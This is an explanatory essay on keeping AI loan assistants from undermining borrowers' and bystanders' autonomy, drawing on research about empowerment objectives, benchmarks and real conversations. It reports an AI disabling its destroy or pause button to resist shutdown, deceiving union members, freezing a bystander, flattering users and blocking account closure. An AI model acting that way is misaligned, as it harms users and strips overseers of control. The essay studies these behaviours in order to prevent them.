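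Ben's protection also depends on how many other people there are. If three people in Ana's position each gained as much as she did, the total penalty would fall from 0.625 to 0.594, even with ξ at 1. In a later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) prove a limit of this kind for the case where everyone has just 1 bit, a single choice between two outcomes. Taking away one person's last choice is never worth it, however much others gain, if no more than 2^ξ − 1 others gain. With ξ at 1, the limit is one other person. Protecting Ben's last choice against gains to 100 other borrowers would take a ξ of about 6.7.

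The later paper derives this type of formula from axioms. One is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement, as long as the stronger person does not end up the weaker of the two. Another is that adding an all-powerful person to the group changes nothing. Someone who rejects any of the axioms need not accept the formula.

The only experiment so far comes from the 2025 paper. In a small simulated grid world, a robot shared a space with one human behind a locked door. The robot was not given the human's goal, which was to reach a particular square beyond the door. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is encouraging, but an experiment with one human cannot test whether the formula is fair between people.

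### Bystanders in simulations

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how an assistant affects a bystander it does not serve. In their simulations, a user and a bystander each tried to reach a series of goals on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, while an assistant learned to help only the user. The researchers measured how much the bystander's actions affected where things ended up three steps later. They counted the bystander as disempowered if this influence was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

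They trained assistants with two objectives, one to increase the user's empowerment and the other to work out the user's goal and help them reach it. They tried both in 100 random layouts for each of four levels of ability. These are the shares of layouts in which the bystander lost influence:

| What the assistant could do | Increase the user's empowerment | Infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
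| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences between objectives could be due to chance in the first two rows, but are large in the last two. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and learned to stop them by freezing the bystander. The other assistant assumed the bystander moved at random when it predicted the user's future, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander. The harm therefore depended on how the objective led assistants to use their abilities, and more capable assistants were not always more harmful.

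Some of the disempowerment came from the assistant doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no need to go there. This counted as disempowerment because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have freed the bystander. People who think harming someone is worse than failing to help would want to report the two separately. In lending, Ana's assistant harms Ben if it books appointments he would otherwise have had, but only fails to help him if it never tells him about a cheap lender.

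Yang and colleagues also tested a joint objective that adds the bystander's empowerment to the user's. It raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals. A simple sum can help bystanders, but it does not guarantee them anything, as Ben's case shows. The assistant must also know what each bystander can do, which is unrealistic when there are many.

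### Applying the principle as rules

Woodgate and Ajmeri propose applying equality of autonomy as a set of rules. Designers could write the rules in advance, have the system learn them from observation, or combine the two.

The loan assistant's main rule might be never to do anything likely to push a person below the minimum for options, competence or independence. If the minimum for options is 2 bits, this rule forbids the bookings that reduce Ben's options by 1 bit, however many people would gain. The assistant could then choose the remaining action that helps its user most.

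A rule like this still requires the assistant to predict consequences, such as what the bookings would do to Ben. It also needs a limit on acceptable risk, because almost any action has a tiny chance of pushing somebody below the minimum. And it doesn't determine what to do when every available action leaves someone below the minimum. Heitzig and Potham mention this difficulty in their 2026 paper when they consider forbidding any fall in people's long-term power, which they warn may be impossible. A sensible fallback is to choose the action that leaves the smallest total shortfall from the minimum.

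Rules can also forbid methods that might increase a total. Heitzig and Potham accept that an AI system maximising people's power might give them false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. For example, it might tell each member of a borrowers' union that all the others had already agreed to hold out for a lower fee. The union might get a better deal, but its members would have acted on a lie. A designer who objects to this needs a rule against deception as well as a better formula. It is probably safest to treat the minimum and honesty as rules, and to use an inequality-averse total only to choose among the actions they allow.

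### Whom the assistant serves

A borrower who asks the app for advice may assume that it works for them. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, study how AI affects people's ability to govern themselves within a particular area of skill, and recommend, among other things, specifying the system's role carefully. The lender could limit its assistant to explaining loans and comparing their costs, and leave selling to a separate, clearly labelled part of the app. A label alone would do little, as the experiments with sponsored books showed, so the assistant should also have no sales target.

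The assistant's role should also specify what it may do without asking. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, states that people should hand decisions to an AI system only explicitly and intentionally, and in general never secretly. Ana might let an assistant book one appointment but not ten. Instructions that limit it to one would also leave appointments for Ben.

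*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. A business that builds a product on Claude may restrict what the model does, but may not turn it against users. Claude should respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives and encourage them to think independently. The document accepts reliance on Claude when the person would endorse it on reflection. Ana might happily rely on an assistant for arithmetic all her life, but regret letting it decide how much debt she could bear.

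The constitution allows Claude to influence people through evidence and sound arguments, but not by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or would expect them to be upset if they found out, the constitution treats that as a warning sign. The selective insurance recommendations fail this test, since the 30 buyers whom the policy does not suit would probably be upset to learn that the assistant had known this. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* highlights a more specific rule, that Claude must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know. These rules describe what a developer intends, so a lender that uses such a model still has to test how it behaves in the lender's own app.

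### Selecting and ordering the options

In *Liberal AI* (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls AI tools that help people choose "choice engines". He argues that they can preserve autonomy while helping people overcome missing information and biases that harm their future selves. In *Brave New World?* (2025), he insists on a high degree of freedom of choice, because consumers care about different things. He also suggests that choice engines might consider harm to other people, and might nudge or even require consumers to do the same.

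A choice engine for Ana could begin by asking what she needs the money for and when she expects to be paid. It could then group equivalent loans, remove those she cannot get, and put the cheapest suitable loan first, whoever offers it. She should be able to reorder the list, for instance by speed, and see which loans the assistant left out and why. Otherwise she cannot tell whether it removed a loan because it was unsuitable or because a rival was selling it.

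Heitzig and Potham's measure offers one way to decide how many options to show. Suppose each loan serves a different goal, and a borrower is seven times as likely to pick the loan they want as any particular other one. With two loans, the chance of picking the right one is 7 in 8. Squaring that chance for each loan and adding the results gives 1.53, as though the borrower could reliably reach about one and a half goals. The figure is highest with six loans, at 2.04, and falls to 1.45 with twenty because mistakes are so common. An assistant using this measure would therefore offer six loans, while one using the original empowerment measure would offer as many as it could.

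The designer should not take this number too literally, since real borrowers don't make mistakes at random. They may overlook a penalty every time, or always choose the first loan on the list. But the calculation suggests making the loans easier to compare before cutting any. If clearer explanations made the borrower twenty times as likely to pick the loan they wanted as any other, the best number would rise to nineteen.

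### When to recommend something

Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies to Sunstein that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. Liberals such as Mill and Hayek defended freedom of choice partly because they thought people know their own interests best. If a choice engine can predict better than Ana what she will want next year, this defence weakens each time the engine improves. She would technically still be free to refuse its advice, but she might never have a good reason to.

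People who value autonomy only as a means to good choices may have to accept this conclusion. Equality of autonomy gives people a claim to control even when someone else would choose better for them, which is another reason to leave the decision with Ana. But people lose no autonomy by taking good advice, and an assistant that refused to recommend anything would be irritating and often useless.

The assistant can reduce the risk by asking Ana whether she cares more about the total cost or about keeping the monthly payments low, and basing its recommendation on her answer. It can then give its main reason and say what would change its advice. For example, it could say that the credit union's loan is cheaper but takes four days, so she should choose another loan if she needs the money tomorrow. She can check that reason against her own circumstances, which she couldn't do if the assistant only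 showed "Best for you" beside a button.

For large decisions, Buijsman and colleagues recommend supporting reflective practice. Before showing Ana any loans, the assistant might ask her to write down the most she could afford to repay each month. If she later chooses one with higher monthly repayments, it could remind her of the figure and ask what has changed. She would still be free to take the loan.

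### How to show uncertainty

Suppose the assistant estimates that Ben has a 90% chance of repaying on time. He may find this easier to understand as a frequency, with 10 of every 100 similar borrowers paying late. The lender can test the estimate by checking whether about 10% of borrowers with that score pay late.

A borrower also needs to know when to stop trusting an estimate. Philosophers call a reason to give up a belief a "defeater", and Buijsman and colleagues recommend building such reasons into AI systems. Ben's 90% estimate might be based on the assumption that he works as many hours as he did last month. If his employer cut his hours yesterday, he has information that the assistant lacks, but he can use it only if he has been told about that assumption. The app could show the assumption beside the estimate and let him correct it.

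Percentages and warnings will not help much if the assistant's role encourages people to obey it. In *The role of digital literacy in maintaining autonomy in AI decision-support* (2025), Buijsman and colleagues argue that the role given to an AI system is crucial to preserving autonomy, even when the system shows how uncertain it is. If Ben has to accept the assistant's recommendation before he can see any other loan, a more accurate percentage will give him little extra control.

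### When to slow people down

Asking someone to confirm an instruction can catch a mistake, but it takes time. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper models this trade-off. A person wants one of two actions, and the assistant may require the same instruction several times before it obeys. If the instructions conflict, the person starts again. Each instruction has some chance of being a slip, and each step of delay reduces the value of reaching the goal by 1%. If slips happen 10% of the time, one confirmation is best, giving the person a score of 0.964, compared with 0.891 for no confirmation and 0.958 for two. If slips happen only 1% of the time, it is best not to ask for confirmation.

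Under the model's assumptions, every confirmation is a fresh chance to notice a mistake. People who click "yes" out of habit will repeat their mistakes, so a second identical button may achieve nothing. The assistant could instead ask Ben to choose the total he will owe from three figures.

Delay also harms some people more than others. If Ben needs his car tomorrow, a compulsory two-day pause could make him miss a shift at work. The lender could let him borrow immediately but make him wait a day before adding insurance or rolling the debt into a larger loan. This would protect him from extras he might regret and still let him repair the car. The lender should not delay cancellations unless cancelling would do serious and permanent damage.

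### How to contest a decision or leave

Heitzig and Potham's objective gives an AI system a worrying reason to stop people from ending their use of it. In a simple model with a pause button and a destroy button, the system would usually let people pause it but disable the destroy button, because it predicts that they would have less power without its help. If it estimated that its help was valuable enough, it might disable the pause button too. By the same logic, the loan assistant could hide the link for closing an account because it predicted that borrowers would manage their money worse alone.

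People therefore need a way out that the assistant doesn't control. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* calls for people to supervise a system whenever it is operating and to be able to switch off part or all of it. In its case for Dora, an AI voice agent for healthcare, *Ethics in conversation* (2023) similarly says that people should be able to intervene physically if the agent malfunctions. The lender could put a "close my account" button on every page and let people download their payment history, which they may need to show another lender.

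Leaving is little use to Ben if no one else will lend to him, so he also needs a way to contest decisions. If the lender refuses him, the app should show him which facts counted against him, let him correct any errors, and pass the case to someone with the authority to reverse the decision. Suppose the lender refuses 1,000 people, 40 object, and it reverses 20 of those refusals. This success rate suggests that some of the 960 people who didn't object were also wrongly refused. The proportion of wrongful refusals may be lower in that group, because people with strong cases are more likely to object. The lender can estimate that proportion by reviewing a random sample of the group's cases.

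### Testing with HumanAgencyBench

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI assistants support human agency, defined as people's capacity to shape their future deliberately through action. It covers six behaviours, with 500 messages for each. One AI model, GPT-4.1, wrote the messages in the role of users, and another, o3, graded the replies, starting each at 10 points and deducting some for each fault.

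In one test, a student asked for help with a statistics problem but didn't want a direct explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked a guiding question and suggested an experiment, and scored 10. Claude 3 Haiku lost 7 points for explaining the answer outright, and further deductions for leaving the student nothing to do brought its score to 0.

The average scores of 25 models, as percentages, were:

| Behaviour | Average | Examples of the variation |
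|---|---|---|
| Asking about missing information | 24.2 | Twelve older models scored under 10; four of the newest scored 62 to 81 |
| Not steering people away from unusual values | 42.1 | Meta's models averaged 56.2, Anthropic's 25.1 |
| Correcting misinformation | 39.6 | xAI's models averaged 50.6 |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39.2 | Anthropic's models averaged 59.5, xAI's 17.8 |
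| Encouraging learning | 33.5 | Claude 4.1 Opus scored 62.0, GPT-5 42.9 |
| Declining to act as a partner or professional | 33.0 | Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.7 |

The scores are most useful as evidence that progress on one behaviour does not bring progress on the others. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting unusual values, and its newer models did much worse than its older ones at declining close relationships. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, so the scores are not a guide to which one to use now. All the Anthropic models tested came out before the company's 2026 constitution.

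It is debatable whether every tested behaviour supports autonomy. The test for important decisions penalises an assistant that tells a stressed user what to do, even when the user has asked it to decide. Someone who believes that delegating can be autonomous might score the same reply higher. The test for unusual values has a clearer justification. Its imaginary users care about things such as palindromes and must give up money or another ordinary benefit to follow their values. A lender could adapt this test with a borrower who refuses to pay interest for religious reasons, and check whether the assistant looks for an interest-free loan or keeps mentioning how cheap ordinary loans are.

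Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58. Individual people's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. It is reassuring that the AI grader was closer to the general opinion than a typical person was, but the low agreement among people suggests that they had different ideas of what counts as good support.

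The benchmark uses only AI-written messages in English. Each test covers a single reply, so it cannot detect an assistant that gradually takes over someone's decisions. Small changes to the messages can also have a large effect on scores. An older version of Claude asked clarifying questions unusually often, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the message, such as a word limit. A lender therefore has to run such tests with its own instructions in place. Sturgeon and colleagues also advise developers not to train models to maximise the scores. An assistant that asked a question before every answer might score well while wasting people's time.

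### What happens in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for loss of control in 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. They call people disempowered when their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. To protect privacy, AI models classified the conversations, and the researchers saw only summaries of grouped conversations. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

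Since a conversation rarely reveals what a person truly values, the ratings mostly measure the potential for disempowerment. The potential for severely distorted beliefs was the most common severe type, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe delegation of moral judgements or personal actions was rarer, but about 1 in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, for example someone in an acute crisis.

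Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. It was also more common when users were vulnerable, dependent on the AI, emotionally attached to it or inclined to treat it as an authority. Borrowers under financial pressure may well be vulnerable, so a lender should not assume the low overall rate applies to its app.

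Some conversations showed signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values. Some had sent messages drafted by the AI and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

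The classifications are also uncertain. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale that allows many disagreements between "moderate" and "severe". False alarms are a particular problem when the category is rare. The 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations, and about 750 of them would be false alarms if the classifier rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe. The screening step also missed about 10% of the conversations that should have gone forward, which would push the estimate down.

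The study's bigger limitation for judging equality of autonomy is that it deliberately leaves out people's circumstances. By its definition, even a prisoner can be empowered if they understand their situation and act on their own values. If Ben knows exactly what his loan costs and takes it because he has no alternative, the study would not count him as disempowered. A lender that used only this method could report very low rates of disempowerment even if most of its customers had no alternative.

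### Signs of failure in the logs

Sharma and colleagues found that outright invention by the AI was rare. False beliefs were more likely to grow when a user looked for agreement, the AI agreed emphatically, and the user built on its answer. Someone reading the loan assistant's logs should therefore look at how a conversation develops, because each reply may seem harmless alone. These signs combine the study's patterns with the design choices above:

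| Failure | What the log contains | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering agreement | Ben says he is sure to get overtime, and the assistant praises his plan and suggests a larger loan | Whether it ever asked what would happen without the overtime |
| False precision | "You have a 93% chance of approval", with no data behind it | How often such predictions come true |
| Taking over decisions | Ben repeatedly asks "what should I do?" and accepts every answer | Whether it asked about his aims or offered alternatives |
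| Writing a person's words | Ben sends a letter to his landlord exactly as drafted | Whether he still thinks, a week later, that it said what he meant |
| Steering | Long praise for the lender's loan and half a sentence on the credit union's | Whether the emphasis changes when the two lenders' names are swapped |
| Blocking the exit | A request to close an account, followed by new offers | Whether leaving takes longer than joining |

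None of these signs is proof, because a borrower may accept every answer because the answers are good, or send a letter unchanged because it says what they wanted to say. In the study, users pushed back less often than they accepted advice, so silence is common even when something is wrong. The lender should also read a random sample of ordinary conversations to find out how often the same signs appear when nothing has gone wrong.

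Harm to bystanders may not appear in the log. If Ana's assistant booked the last cheap appointment, her log would show a satisfied user and a completed task. To find the harm, an auditor would have to look at the people who could not get an appointment that day.

### Why satisfaction is a poor test

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were rated positively more often than average, for all three types. So were conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average only when there were signs that users had acted against their values or accepted judgements that were not their own, and many of these users had expressed regret.

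This pattern makes sense because people can only mark an assistant down for failures they notice. A borrower talked into an unsuitable loan may leave the conversation feeling relieved and well informed. Earlier experiments with biased assistants had similar results. However, only some users give ratings, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better answer, so the study does not prove that users prefer to lose control.

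The share of rated conversations with potential for disempowerment also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the models changed, people became more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people were giving ratings.

Ratings can do more damage if a developer uses them for training. Many developers train a preference model to predict which of several answers people will like, then train the assistant to produce answers that the model scores highly. Sharma and colleagues tested one preference model on 360 invented conversations designed to lead an assistant to take over. They generated 32 answers to each and selected the one the model scored highest. The selected answers were about as likely to be disempowering as answers chosen at random. Although the developer had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers,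 it neither favoured disempowering answers much nor reliably screened them out.

A lender could ask borrowers better questions a month after the loan: whether they would make the same choice again, what other loans they could have had, and what a late payment would have cost. Suppose 900 of 1,000 borrowers gave the assistant a thumbs up on the day, but 300 of those 900 later say they would choose differently. Some of the 300 may have had bad luck, such as an unexpected bill. To separate luck from bad advice, the lender could ask the same questions of the borrowers who get a plain table of costs in the randomised test for loss of skill. If only 150 in 900 of them would choose differently, the assistant is probably making people's choices worse, despite its high ratings.
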